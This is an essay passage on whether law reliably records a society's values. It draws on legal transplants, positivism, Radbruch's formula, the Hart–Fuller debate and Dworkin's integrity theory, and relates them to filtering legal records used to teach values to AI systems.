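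Her examples also show how hard it can be to say which value a law expresses. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Three years later, in *Muller v. Oregon*, the Court upheld a limit that applied only to women, citing their supposed frailty and dependency and their role in childbearing. MacKinnon is unsure whether laws like this helped or hurt women. They benefited some female workers, but demeaned women in general and probably kept some of them from competing with men for jobs. They also set precedents that eventually supported hours and wage laws for everyone. A reader could reasonably infer from *Muller* concern for workers, contempt for women, or male workers' wish for less competition.

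### Borrowed law

Law can also fail to reflect a society's values because it came from another society. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argued that borrowing had been the main source of change in Western private law, which covers matters such as contracts, property and inheritance. He called the movement of a rule, or a whole system of law, from one country or people to another a transplant. Lawmakers borrow because it is easier than inventing, and because some foreign sources, above all Roman law, carry prestige. Rules have therefore become established in societies very unlike the ones that produced them. Watson concluded that private law owes more to the traditions of lawyers than to the character or needs of a people.

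Turkey adopted the Swiss Civil Code in 1926 with few changes. Its government wanted to modernise the country and replace Islamic family law. The code banned polygamy and recognised only civil marriage. Many rural couples went on marrying in religious ceremonies, and parliament had to pass a series of laws to make their children legitimate. These later laws are better evidence of how villagers thought about marriage than the code is.

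Brian Tamanaha, an American legal scholar, saw a more extreme case early in his career as an assistant attorney general of Yap, in Micronesia. The experience led to his book *A General Jurisprudence of Law and Society* (2001), and Twining (2003) quotes his account of Yap in *A Post-Westphalian Conception of Law*. Yap's law came entirely from the United States, as did most of the people who ran the legal system. The law banned discrimination, but Yap had a thriving caste system. Yapese custom required the community itself to respond to certain offences, but the law treated these responses as vigilantism. Elections were free, but candidates usually stood unopposed because nobody could win without the approval of traditional leaders. Court opinions were in legal English, which many people could not follow. Tamanaha found that most people avoided state law and that it did little to keep order.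 He later attacked the mirror thesis, which he thought pervaded Western legal theory.

By most modern standards, Yap's ban on discrimination was better than its caste system. A filter that removed only unjust laws would keep the ban, and an AI system would then attribute to the Yapese a value that their customs contradicted.

The American legal historian Lawrence Friedman defended the link between law and society. In *A History of American Law* (1973), he treated law as a product of economic and social pressures, with very little independence from them. He thought that old rules survive because they still serve some purpose, or at least don't get in anyone's way. On this view, a text's origin matters less than why a country adopted and kept it and how people use it. Turkey's experience gives him some support, since its legislators set a lower minimum age for marriage than the Swiss had and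 lowered it again in 1938.

But Friedman's "society" includes its inequalities. He thought more powerful groups press their demands harder and get more of what they want. So he could be right that law closely follows society, and Marx could also be right about whose wishes it follows.

Tamanaha, in *A Realistic Theory of Law*, later described law and society as influencing each other. People can come to value a rule because they grew up under it, so a rule's foreign origin does not prove that they reject it now. According to *A New Historical Jurisprudence?* (2018), Savigny had similarly defended his reliance on Roman law by pointing out that nations also get their religions from elsewhere. A German Christian in 1814 was no less sincere because Christianity had begun in the Middle East. However, Germans had lived with Roman law for centuries and had largely adopted it themselves, while the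 Yapese had done neither with American law.

Borrowing between legal systems also makes it harder to identify values that many societies share. British officials used the Indian Penal Code as a model in Burma, Ceylon, the Straits Settlements and Sudan, among other places, and often copied particular offences, such as the one in section 377. An AI system that found the same offence in ten penal codes might conclude that it reflected a nearly universal human value.

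Suppose we are testing the claim that a rule appeals to most people everywhere, and each independent enactment of the rule has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the claim. Ten independent enactments would have a combined ratio of 4¹⁰, or more than a million. If one country wrote the rule and a colonial power then imposed it on nine others regardless of what anyone there thought, the combined ratio for all ten is still only 4.

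Voluntary borrowing falls in between. If a country copies the rule 60% of the time when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, each copy has a ratio of 1.2. If the nine countries decide separately, their copies have a combined ratio of 1.2⁹, or about 5.2, which is slightly more than the ratio for one independent enactment. With the original included, the combined ratio is about 21.

An observer might learn more from what a legislature changes in a borrowed code than from what it copies. If it rewrites three articles out of a thousand, somebody had a reason to change those three.

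### Validity and merit

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham heard Blackstone lecture at Oxford and thought Blackstone confused explaining the law with praising it. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), Bentham separated the "expositor", who explains what the law is, from the "censor", who says what it ought to be. His follower John Austin wrote in 1832, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." This separation became central to legal positivism, the view that whether something is law depends on social facts, not on whether it is good.

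Positivists have disagreed about which facts determine what the law is. For Austin, laws were commands, backed by the threat of punishment, from a sovereign whom most people habitually obeyed. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this makes law too much like a gunman's orders. He argued that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", officials' shared practice for identifying valid law, such as treating whatever Parliament enacts as binding. Hart's former student Joseph Raz held that it must always be possible to identify the law without making a moral argument. MacKinnon opens her chapter with a 1909 remark by the American jurist John Chipman Gray that if judges reach a wrong result, "it is none the less law".

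On Hart's account, officials must accept the rule of recognition as a standard for their own conduct, but ordinary people need only obey, and they may do so out of fear or habit. Hart recognised that in an extreme case only officials might accept the system, and he called such a society "deplorably sheeplike". A valid rule is therefore direct evidence that officials recognised it as binding, but conclusions about what other people valued need further support.

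State law in Yap may have had even less popular acceptance than law in Hart's extreme case. Twining reports Tamanaha's view that it existed as a social fact because officials ran it, although most Yapese ignored it. In *Sociological Approaches to Theories of Law*, Tamanaha (2022) criticises legal philosophers for holding on to a "false social efficacy thesis", the idea that law exists only where the population generally obeys it.

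The separation of validity from merit applies to all law, even a popular statute from a healthy democracy, but it is the weakest argument against using law as evidence. Positivists hold that a law can be valid without having merit, but they don't deny that laws and values tend to go together. Hart, who defended the separation against the American jurist Lon Fuller in 1958, also thought that popular morality had deeply influenced the law everywhere. An observer needs to know how strong that influence was in a particular place, which positivism doesn't address.

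### What law leaves out

Much of what people value hardly appears in law. No court will order someone to be a loyal friend or a patient parent. Under the traditional common-law rule, which most American states still follow, a stranger may watch a child drown without trying to help. Few people would conclude that Americans don't care whether children drown. French law makes it a crime to leave someone in danger when helping would be safe, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the French care more.

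Bentham gave some reasons for these gaps. He thought that punishment had little chance of stamping out drunkenness or fornication, and that the spying needed to catch offenders would do more harm than the offences. He also thought ingratitude and rudeness were too vague to define safely. So law mostly forbids things that officials can define, detect and prove without doing too much harm. An AI system that learned from law alone might treat a parking offence as more serious than the betrayal of a friend.

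The absence of a rule is weak evidence. Legislators may have left a subject alone because they thought law was the wrong tool or because, as MacKinnon argues in the case of women, the people in charge were already getting what they wanted.

### Suffrage, legitimacy and reasons

The argument from power weakens as more people share power. Marx and Engels listed the "despotic inroads on the rights of property" that a victorious working class would make, including a heavy progressive income tax and free schooling for all children. Many countries introduced both without a revolution as the vote spread, often over the objections of wealthy taxpayers. A Marxist can answer that the owners made small concessions to keep most of what they had, much as Bell explained *Brown*. Even then, a concession shows that the wishes of the people who won it had begun to matter.

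Wide suffrage doesn't fully answer this objection. The Court decided *Milliken* nine years after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and MacKinnon wrote nearly seventy years after American women won a constitutional right to vote. A minority with full voting rights can still lose every vote that matters to it. The law may then be very poor evidence of what the minority values, even if it is good evidence of what the majority wants.

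The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson found some evidence of shared values even in law made by a narrow elite. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) studies the Black Act, which Parliament passed in 1723 against people who blackened their faces to poach deer. The act created around fifty capital offences, and Thompson had no doubt that it served the landowners and politicians behind it. But he argued that rulers also use law to convince people that their rule is fair, and that this fails if the law is openly rigged. The law therefore has to follow its own procedures and meet some standards of fairness, and sometimes it has to actually be just. As a result, the eighteenth-century English government occasionally lost in its own courts.

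If Thompson is right, requirements such as a fair hearing and proof of guilt are evidence of standards that both rulers and ruled accepted. The argument is strongest where rulers need some consent. South Carolina's planters controlled enslaved people by force, and when they appealed to natural justice in the act of 1740, they were probably addressing one another and officials in London. Thompson acknowledged that English law became an instrument of empire in the colonies, but he thought it also restrained colonial governments a little.

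The American legal historian Morton Horwitz replied in 1977 that equal formal rules also help the wealthy and the shrewd, who are better at using them. Two American civil rights provisions dating from an 1866 act partly support both men's views. They grant all citizens the same rights to make contracts and hold property that white citizens enjoy. Leong finds in *Enjoyed by White Citizens* that these rights remain profoundly unequal in practice, but she also sees the provisions as a powerful tool for reform.

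The reasons given in legal documents are also evidence of values, and they can suggest different values from the rules themselves. A court that justifies its decision by appealing to local control expects readers to respect local control, even if Bell is right about what the decision achieved. In *State v. Mann* (1829), the Supreme Court of North Carolina overturned the conviction of a man who had shot Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired, as she ran from a whipping. Judge Thomas Ruffin held that a master's power over a slave "must be absolute", then confessed that he felt the harshness of this. Ruffin owned people himself and had been a partner in a slave-trading business, so he may not have meant it, but he evidently expected some readers in a slave state to find the rule hard to accept. An AI system that learned only the holding would miss that expectation.

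## The case that law is evidence once unjust law is discounted

Someone who accepts much of the argument from power can still think the legal record is worth reading once its worst parts are removed. Two legal philosophers proposed ways to remove them, which they considered part of law itself. The German Gustav Radbruch held that a statute can be so unjust that it isn't law. The American Ronald Dworkin held that judges should read past decisions in their morally best light and may treat some as mistakes. Both were advising judges on how to decide cases, so their theories need some adjustment before we can use them to filter evidence.

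### Radbruch's formula

Radbruch was a minister of justice in the Weimar Republic, and the Nazis dismissed him from his university post in 1933. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, Radbruch (1946) argued that German lawyers were defenceless against criminal statutes because positivism had led them to separate a law's validity from its merit. He held that rulers with enough power can force people to follow a statute, but that power alone can't give anyone a duty to follow it.

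Radbruch held that an unjust statute normally remains law. People can know what even a bad statute requires of them, and he counted this legal certainty as part of justice. He made two exceptions. Under what scholars now call the intolerability test, a statute must give way when its conflict with justice reaches "an intolerable degree". Under what they call the disavowal test, a statute isn't law if its makers were not even attempting justice and "deliberately betrayed" equality. Radbruch admitted that he could not say exactly where injustice becomes intolerable, but he thought the disavowal test was clear. He wrote that whole portions of Nazi law had never been valid under it.

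German courts were already facing such cases. In November 1945 a court in Wiesbaden held that the statutes confiscating Jewish property had been void from the moment they were enacted. In Thuringia, a justice department clerk named Puttfarken had informed on a merchant, Göttig, for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A Nazi-era court sentenced Göttig to death. After the war, a Thuringian court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, and Radbruch pointed out that this meant the judges who had condemned Göttig were murderers.

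West Germany's highest courts later adopted the formula. In 1968 the Federal Constitutional Court applied it to a 1941 decree that had stripped Jewish emigrants of German citizenship. The court held that the decree conflicted so intolerably with basic justice that it had been void from the start.

Courts used the formula again after German reunification, when they tried guards who had shot people at the Berlin Wall. In December 1984 two East German guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, as he tried to climb the Wall with a ladder. More than two hours passed before he reached a hospital, where he died. The guards relied on a 1982 border law that allowed them to shoot to prevent serious crimes, and officials treated many escape attempts as serious crimes. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice upheld their convictions, though both received suspended sentences. The court acknowledged that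 the shootings were not comparable to Nazi mass murder but found that putting the ban on crossing above a person's life was an intolerable injustice. It also held that East German law had never justified the shooting when properly read in light of a human rights treaty the country had ratified.

Applying the formula to East Germany's legal record would remove the permission to shoot and keep the treaty's promise that people could leave. The promise is the better rule, but the government did not intend to honour it when it signed the treaty. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, before the Wall went up, and their leaving is better evidence than either text of how East Germans felt about being able to leave.

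### The informer case and the Hart–Fuller debate

In 1944 a German soldier home on leave made insulting remarks about Hitler to his wife. She reported him because she wanted to be rid of him. A military tribunal sentenced him to death, but the authorities later sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 an appeal court in Bamberg found the wife guilty of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. She had argued that his remarks were a crime under the statutes of the time. According to the summary that reached English-speaking lawyers, the court answered that those statutes offended the conscience of all decent people and so could not protect her.

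Hart attacked this reasoning in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. He thought the court had faced a choice between two evils, leaving the woman unpunished or giving up the principle that nobody should be punished for an act that was lawful at the time. Hart thought that pretending the statutes had never been law hid this choice. If Germans wanted to punish her, he preferred that they pass "a frankly retrospective law" (quoted in Gross 2021). In his view, people who object to a wicked law should say that it is law and that it is too evil to obey.

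Fuller replied in the same issue. He doubted that the Nazis had kept enough of a legal system for Hart's description to apply. They passed retroactive laws to excuse killings and relied on secret laws, and their courts ignored the wording of statutes when doing so suited the party. One statute in the informer case dealt with public remarks, and Fuller questioned how it could cover what a man said to his wife at home.

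Fuller later turned these complaints into eight requirements: laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must follow them. *Dworkin and Unjust Law* (Dyzenhaus, 2022) uses these requirements to defend a revised version of Dworkin's theory. Fuller thought that a government that completely fails any one of them does not have a legal system. He also thought they restrain evil, because rulers find it harder to pursue a vicious aim if they have to state it openly and justify it consistently. Hart answered that a government could meet all eight and still do terrible things.

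The summary both men relied on was wrong. In 1960 H. O. Pappe showed that the Bamberg court had convicted the wife without declaring the statutes invalid. Its grounds were that nothing obliged her to inform and that she had done so for private reasons. Hart acknowledged the correction in *The Concept of Law*, but the debate continued because its main question did not depend on the details of the case.

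Anyone using law as evidence has reason to prefer Hart's approach to the one he attacked. Even if we decide that the Nazi statutes were not law, officials wrote and enforced them, and they are strong evidence of what the Nazi leadership wanted. Atiq, in *There Are No Easy Counterexamples to Legal Anti-Positivism*, reports a common complaint that theories like Fuller's exclude too many rules that have all the usual marks of law. He thinks the complaint rests on too narrow a view of the morality involved. A normative filter can avoid this dispute by keeping an unjust statute as evidence of its makers' aims and giving it no weight as evidence of considered values.

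Fuller's requirements would be a poor filter for slave law, since South Carolina's act of 1740 was public and fairly clear, and it lasted until 1865. Publicity still matters to evidence, because people can't object to a rule they have never seen. If a secret decree survives for twenty years, its survival is no evidence of whether the public tolerated it.

### What a threshold of extreme injustice lets through

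Radbruch's formula deals with slave codes more directly. The Virginia act of 1662 and the South Carolina act of 1740 turned people and their descendants into property, which was a clearly deliberate betrayal of equality. A defender of the 1740 act could cite its clause on natural justice as an attempt to be fair, but the act would still fail the intolerability test, since few injustices are worse than hereditary slavery.

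Coverture is a harder case. If lawmakers and judges sincerely believed, as Blackstone did, that it protected wives, they were attempting justice, however badly, and the disavowal test may not apply. The intolerability test would probably remove a husband's power to confine his wife and the rule that he could not be guilty of raping her, which English courts abandoned only in 1991. It is much less likely to remove his right to the rents from her land or the requirement that his name appear on her lawsuits. Radbruch would probably have called these last two rules flawed but valid.

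Radbruch set the threshold high to protect legal certainty. People rely on existing statutes when they buy land and make wills, and they need to be able to predict what judges will do. This reason largely disappears when a law is used only as evidence. A researcher who gives no weight to an 1830 decision about a wife's property does not affect anyone's title to land. A filter for evidence can therefore use a lower threshold than Radbruch's. It can also discount a rule by degrees, while a judge usually has to either apply a statute or set it aside.

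The choice of threshold can make a large difference. Suppose a legal record contains 1,000 rules, and people would stand by 700 of them on reflection and reject the other 300, of which only 60 are extremely unjust. If Radbruch's threshold removed exactly those 60, it would leave 940 rules, of which 700, or about 74%, match people's considered values, compared with 70% before. A stricter filter might remove 240 of the 300 bad rules and wrongly remove 70 good ones, leaving 690 rules, of which 630, or about 91%, match. Counting rules understates what Radbruch's threshold achieves, since the 60 it removes are the worst, but the threshold would still leave most ordinary injustice in place.

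### Dworkin's law as integrity

Dworkin succeeded Hart in the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford and spent much of his career arguing against him. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he set out his theory of "law as integrity", which holds that judges should treat the law as if it expressed one coherent set of principles about justice and fairness, even though many people with different views made it over a long period. To illustrate this, he imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability.

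In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Nicholas Caputo, one of Kolt's co-authors, applies this theory to AI and describes how Hercules would decide a case. Hercules first lists principles that might settle it. He compares them with the precedents in that area of law and drops any that don't match most of the important precedents. He also drops any that don't state a principle of justice, such as a rule that claimants with short surnames win. He then compares the remaining principles with the rest of the legal system. These comparisons are the test of fit. If more than one principle survives, Hercules applies the test of justification and chooses the one that makes the legal record look best as a matter of political morality. He relies partly on his own sense of justice and partly on the community's views about fairness.

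Dworkin meant fit with existing law to be a real constraint. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* gives an example. Dworkin believed that equal citizenship requires a decent minimum of housing, food and medical care, but he thought American courts could not order the government to provide it because the principle did not fit the country's constitutional law.

Hercules can't find an interpretation that fits every past decision, because some of them conflict. Dworkin's "Hard Cases" (1975) therefore distinguishes two effects of a precedent. It settles the situations it directly covers, and it exerts a "gravitational force" on later cases that resemble them. When Hercules classes a precedent as a mistake, he may still apply it to the situations it directly covers, but he stops extending it to new ones. He might class it as a mistake because lawyers have generally stopped accepting the principle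 behind it, or because he can show that it is unfair. He can't do this whenever he likes, because an interpretation that treats most of the record as mistaken fails the test of fit.

This makes Dworkin's filter finer than Radbruch's. An old decision can lose its influence without being extremely unjust, and Hercules can reject the principle a court relied on while keeping something else the decision supports.

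### A coverture example

In the nineteenth century, a husband could sue for the loss of his wife's services and company, which lawyers call consortium, if someone negligently injured her. A wife had no equivalent claim if her husband was injured. The difference came from coverture, under which a husband was entitled to his wife's services but she had no such right to his.

Suppose that Hercules is an American judge in the mid-twentieth century, and a woman whose husband has been badly hurt at work brings this claim. The old precedents are against her, but since 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws".

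Hercules considers two principles. Under the ownership principle, a husband has a right to his wife's services, and anyone who damages them must compensate him. Under the companionship principle, husbands and wives each have an interest in the other's company that the law should protect. The ownership principle fits all the old decisions, but the companionship principle fits only those that compensated husbands, so to accept it Hercules must treat the refusals to compensate wives as mistakes.

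The ownership principle does much worse once he looks beyond this area of law. It conflicts with the Married Women's PropertyActs, women's right to vote, and apparently the guarantee of equal protection. A defender of the old cases could object that the men who adopted the guarantee did not think it would end coverture. In 1873 the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to bar Myra Bradwell from practising law, and a concurring justice cited the legal incapacity of married women. Dworkin's answer to this objection, as summarised in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, is that judges should follow the best interpretation of the framers' concepts, such as equality, rather than the framers' specific views of what those concepts required.

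The companionship principle therefore fits well enough and is plainly more attractive morally, so Hercules adopts it. The old refusals lose their gravitational force, and the wife wins. In 1950 a federal appeals court in Washington did recognise a wife's claim, in *Hitaffer v. Argonne*, and most American states eventually did the same.

Two years later, the British House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Best v Samuel Fox*. Some of the judges regarded the husband's right to sue as a relic of the idea that he owned his wife's services, and they saw no reason to extend it. Parliament abolished the husband's claim in 1982. American and British judges had started from much the same precedents and had come to reject the ownership principle, but they disagreed about whether the precedents contained anything worth keeping.

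The British account is probably better history. Nineteenth-century judges who cared only about a husband's ownership of his wife's services could have made the same awards to husbands and refused the same claims from wives, so the pattern of results is weak evidence that they valued companionship, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. References in their opinions to a wife's affection and company are somewhat better evidence. The best evidence is that so many American courts extended the claim to wives after 1950, when they could have abolished it for both sexes.

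Dworkin's method looks for the most defensible principle that a set of decisions can support, which may be one that nobody held when courts made them. It is therefore better suited to finding considered values than the collective values of the time. Ken Kress, an American legal philosopher, compares the method with Rawls's reflective equilibrium in *Coherentist Methodology is Morally Better Than Either its Proponents Or its Critics Think* (1999), and points out that Dworkin uses statutes and precedents where Rawls used considered judgments. Rawls had already screened those judgments for distortion, whereas Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, starts with whatever legislatures and courts produced, including property rules that husbands made about wives, and has to correct for the distortion later.

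### The dilemma about fit

Larry Alexander and Ken Kress argued in "Against Legal Principles" (1995) that this correction can't work. Legal principles that have to fit an unjust record will inherit some of its injustice, but without that requirement they are simply the principles of morality, and the record contributes nothing. In the consortium example, a judge who insists on matching all the precedents will end up with the ownership principle, while one who prefers the companionship principle seems to do so because he already believes that spouses are equals.

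Suppose someone proposes the principle that spouses have equal claims, except in the cases that courts have already decided the other way. This principle matches every past decision and gives the morally correct answer in every future one. If Hercules may use principles like this, he can always satisfy the requirement of fit without letting past decisions influence him.

Dworkin could reply that this is not a principle, because the date of a decision gives no moral reason for treating one wife worse than another. He objected in general to laws that divide people arbitrarily, which he compared to a checkerboard. This is a good answer to the trick, but it makes Hercules rely more on moral judgement, because he now needs it even to decide which candidates are eligible.

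Dworkin also left unclear how much fit he required. Kress finds that he sometimes treated it as an absolute minimum, sometimes as a rule of thumb, and sometimes as one consideration to balance against moral appeal. Kress knows of no persuasive argument for setting the requirement high. He adds that a low requirement would let judges with good moral judgement do more justice and those with poor judgement do more harm. Anyone designing a filter on Dworkin's model must also decide how much fit to require. The looser the requirement, the more the results depend on the moral judgement of whoever applies the filter rather than on the lawmakers of the past.

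*For Legal Principles*, an essay written in Alexander's honour, disputes his larger claim that legal principles cannot exist. It argues that they may exist even if they can't morally justify legal rules, which is the role Dworkin gave them. This could rescue the use of law as evidence, since an observer wants to know which principles people relied on, whether or not they justify anything. But in the consortium cases, asking which principles people relied on leads back to ownership.

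Perry's *Two Models of Legal Principles* (1997) describes an alternative closer to how people ordinarily treat evidence. A later court presumes that the reasoning in earlier cases was correct, and departs from it only when its confidence that the earlier court was wrong passes some threshold. Earlier judges are then something like expert witnesses, whose weight depends on how well placed they were to judge the question. The judges who decided nineteenth-century consortium cases were all men, and many were husbands who benefited from the rule, so a later court shouldn't need much confidence to overcome the presumption.

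Alexander and Kress's dilemma is most damaging if the record must supply the whole moral standard. A record can still be useful if it only narrows the options or draws attention to an interest that a judge might have overlooked, such as the company of a spouse. But requiring fit with the record can also exclude things that people may value, such as the decent minimum of housing in Dworkin's own example.

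### Judges under apartheid

Hercules can treat the coverture decisions as mistakes because much of the surrounding law now conflicts with them, but in apartheid South Africa much of the surrounding law supported white supremacy. In 1984 Raymond Wacks, a South African law professor who accepted Dworkin's theory, urged the country's liberal judges to resign. According to Dyzenhaus, Wacks reasoned that the best theory of South African law had become a racist ideology, so Dworkin's method would require judges to use that ideology whenever a statute was unclear.

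Some decisions seemed to support Wacks's view. In *Minister of the Interior v Lockhat* (1961), Indian residents of Durban challenged the unequal way the government had divided the city into racial zones. The governing statute did not expressly authorise unequal treatment, but the country's highest court held that Parliament must have intended it. In 1980, however, the same court ruled that Nonceba Komani could live with her husband in Cape Town. A statute gave her that right, and the court struck down a regulation officials had used to take it away.

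Dyzenhaus bases his defence of Dworkin partly on his own studies of apartheid law. He argues that legislators who want to deny some people's dignity as responsible agents must either state that aim openly or give officials powers that no court may review. Either way they depart from Fuller's requirements, because the law is no longer general or officials have no rule they must follow. He concludes that judges should read any less explicit statute as if Parliament had meant to treat people as equals. If the statute leaves no room for that reading, judges can protest on legal as well as moral grounds.

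A filter could use this observation to flag laws for closer inspection. A rule that names a group and gives it lesser rights is easy to spot in a text, as is a clause that prevents courts from reviewing what officials do to that group. Naming a group does not by itself make a law unjust, since a law reserving benefits for disabled people also does so. The filter would flag South Carolina's slave act and most of coverture, but it would miss the neutral-looking definition of a tribe in the Mashpee case.

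Positivists reply that apartheid judges were lucky to have older legal principles to draw on, and that Parliament could have removed those principles at any time. Dyzenhaus thinks that governing through law tends to preserve them. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that they express public values. White voters returned the National Party, which built apartheid, to power at every general election from 1948 until the end of white rule, and the Black majority had no vote in those elections. The principles behind the Komani decision may show the values of generations of lawyers more than those of white voters.

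Dworkin's response to wicked legal systems changed. At first he accepted that legal rights could conflict with moral ones, and that a judge might then have to lie about what the law was. Hart argued that this conceded the positivists' claim that law may have no moral merit, because the soundest theory of a wicked system could then include the idea that Black people deserve less concern than white people.

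Dworkin later distinguished more sharply between explaining a law and justifying it. He thought some ideas are too offensive to count even as bad moral principles, so they can't justify anything, however well they explain what legislators did. He imagined a Nazi statute that allows only "Aryans" to obtain remedies in contract disputes with Jews. An Aryan who has injured a Jew in an accident asks a court to apply the same discrimination to accident law. Racial ideology may correctly explain the contract statute, but on Dworkin's view it can't justify extending the discrimination, so the judge should refuse.

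The best explanation of a law is evidence of what its makers valued, while its best justification, if it has one, at most suggests what people might value on reflection. A filter for considered values should exclude laws that have an explanation but no plausible justification, such as the Virginia act of 1662.

In his last major book, *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin described the Fugitive Slave Acts, which required Americans in free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, as valid law that was too unjust to enforce. Hart had recommended much the same wording for Nazi statutes. Dyzenhaus objects that this moves the injustice out of law and into a separate morality, a separation Dworkin had wanted to avoid. But the description is convenient for sorting evidence, because it keeps the acts in the record and clearly marks them as unjust.

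### From judges to AI systems

Caputo argues that judges and AI models face similar problems. Judges extend the patterns they find in precedent to new cases, and models extend the patterns they find in training data to new prompts. Sometimes several answers fit the past equally well, and they need another basis for choosing. Hercules uses political morality, while some AI models are trained to follow a written list of principles through Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed. People write the principles, an AI model uses them to assess answers, and developers use the assessments to train the model.

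The comparison between Hercules and a model in training fails at the first stage. Caputo notes that Hercules rejects any reading of the precedents that doesn't state a principle of justice, whereas the model fits its data and has no way to class any of it as a mistake.

Developers might hope to correct this later with a principle such as "be just". Caputo describes an experiment in which Kundu and colleagues gave a model little more than an instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved well and detected harmful answers better than a model trained on human ratings, although more specific principles gave developers finer control. But a model has to infer what a vague principle means from its training data, so the moral standard meant to correct the record comes partly from the record itself.

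This is a new version of Alexander and Kress's dilemma. Hercules at least brings his own sense of justice to the precedents. A model trained on Blackstone and the judges who followed him would learn from repeated uses of "protection" as a reason for restricting wives. Its data would also include a great deal of modern writing that condemns coverture, so the older usage's influence would depend on the balance between the two and on how developers trained the model afterwards.

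A more specific alternative is to teach values through examples. Caputo describes a University of Washington project to build a collection of cases for this purpose. The researchers started with legal questions from an online forum and existing case studies. They asked experts which facts mattered to the right response, such as whether children were involved, and used a language model to generate new cases that varied those facts. Members of the public then assessed the new cases and possible AI responses to them. When Caputo wrote, the researchers had not yet used the collection to train a model.

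The approach draws heavily on Cass Sunstein, who thinks that lawyers mainly reason by analogy from agreed examples, without needing a general moral theory. Sunstein accepts that such reasoning can produce morally wrong results. If the agreed examples were coverture decisions, a model that reasoned well by analogy would extend coverture. People therefore have to filter the cases before the model reasons from them, whereas Hercules, Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge, can start with a flawed collection and reject some of it as mistaken.

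Caputo would combine the two. An AI system would draft possible rules and cases that illustrate them, and people would respond to both. In the consortium example, they could compare the ownership principle with the companionship principle, see how each treats an injured husband and an injured wife, and say which old decisions they reject. Their answers would be direct evidence of what they value after some reflection, and the nineteenth-century decisions would be useful mainly as a source of good questions.

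## Whose values did the law record?

People today can say which old decisions they reject, but nobody can interview those who lived under slave law or coverture. Historians have to infer their views from who could vote, who protested and what judges admitted in their opinions. The evidence is better for recent law because political scientists can compare a statute with polls from the time.

### Who could vote

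In 1860, about 4.7 million of the roughly 31.4 million people in the United States, or 15%, voted in the presidential election, and nearly all of them were white men. Black men could vote on equal terms with white men in only five states, all in New England, and no state let women vote. New Jersey had let women vote from 1776 to 1807 if they had property worth fifty pounds, but under coverture a wife's personal property belonged to her husband, so in practice the women who qualified were single or widowed.

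Slaveholders held about 3.95 million people in 1860, or 32% of the population of the fifteen slave states and 57% of South Carolina's. If all the enslaved people opposed slavery, they alone would have made opponents a majority in South Carolina. Across the slave states, opponents would have been a majority if just over a quarter of free people also opposed it. Nobody knows whether that many did, since dissent was dangerous in much of the South and nobody ran polls.

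After the Reform Act of 1832, about 800,000 men in Britain could vote for Parliament, out of a population of about 24 million. Owners in the British colonies then held roughly 800,000 people in slavery. Women could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, so only men elected the Parliaments that kept coverture and those that dismantled it in 1870 and 1882.

Those two acts took money and control from husbands, so they are decent evidence that many men had changed their minds about marriage. But many of these men were also fathers, and a wealthy father had his own reasons to keep his daughter's inheritance from his son-in-law.

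### Dissent at the time

Objections to slavery are nearly as old as the Virginia act of 1662. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, asked their fellow Quakers in a written protest whether they would accept being sold as slaves themselves. In January 1777 Prince Hall and several other Black men petitioned the Massachusetts legislature to end slavery. They claimed a natural right to freedom and were astonished that Americans had not noticed how well their own arguments against Britain applied to the people they enslaved. Both groups asked slaveholders to apply their own principles consistently, which is much of what Rawls later meant by reflection. Legislators of the time could therefore have reached a considered judgement against slavery without modern ideas.

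The British Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792, with about 390,000 names. In 1833, the year of the abolition act, petitioners sent in well over a million names, more than the number of men who could vote. About 187,000 of them were on a single petition from women. This is independent evidence that the act's promise of freedom had wide support in Britain, but not that people supported the £20 million for the planters or the years of apprenticeship, which the government conceded after bargaining with the West Indian interest.

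American abolitionists collected hundreds of thousands of signatures, but from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside petitions about slavery without discussing them. The federal statutes of those years show little sign of the campaign.

Enslaved people also left accounts of what they wanted. Mary Prince, who was born into slavery in Bermuda, said in *The History of Mary Prince* (1831), "All slaves want to be free." Abolitionists helped publish most such books and had reasons to choose the ones that served their cause. Enslaved people's efforts to escape are harder to attribute to an editor. Harriet Jacobs hid for nearly seven years in a crawl space in Edenton, North Carolina, before she fled north in 1842. The scholar Jean Fagan Yellin later confirmed much of Jacobs's account from letters and local records.

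The evidence about wives is more mixed. In July 1848 about 300 people attended a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, where 68 women and 32 men signed a Declaration of Sentiments. They complained that the law treated a married woman as "civilly dead" and gave her wages to her husband, and that she had no voice in making it. But the signers were a small group of volunteers, so their views can't be taken as those of wives in general. In 1836 the campaigner Ernestine Rose asked women in New York City to sign a petition for a married women's property bill and got five signatures. She recalled that some women feared men would laugh at them and that others said they already had enough rights.

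If a woman refused to sign because she feared ridicule, we can't tell from her refusal whether she accepted coverture. A woman who said she had rights enough probably accepted it. Her answer is evidence of collective values, but weaker evidence of considered values if she had never heard anyone defend an alternative. By the 1850s the New York campaign was collecting thousands of signatures, which suggests that some of the earlier acceptance did not last once people discussed the issue.

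### Judges who regretted their decisions

Some judges recorded a conflict between law and morality in their opinions. In *Somerset v Stewart* (1772), according to the best-known report of the case, Lord Mansfield called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law that somebody has deliberately made. If he was right, a slave statute is a sign that the practice could not rest on moral reasons alone. But Mansfield was not campaigning against slavery. He had urged the two sides to settle, and he worried about public order and the money owners would lose if the 14,000 or 15,000 enslaved people thought to be in England all went free.

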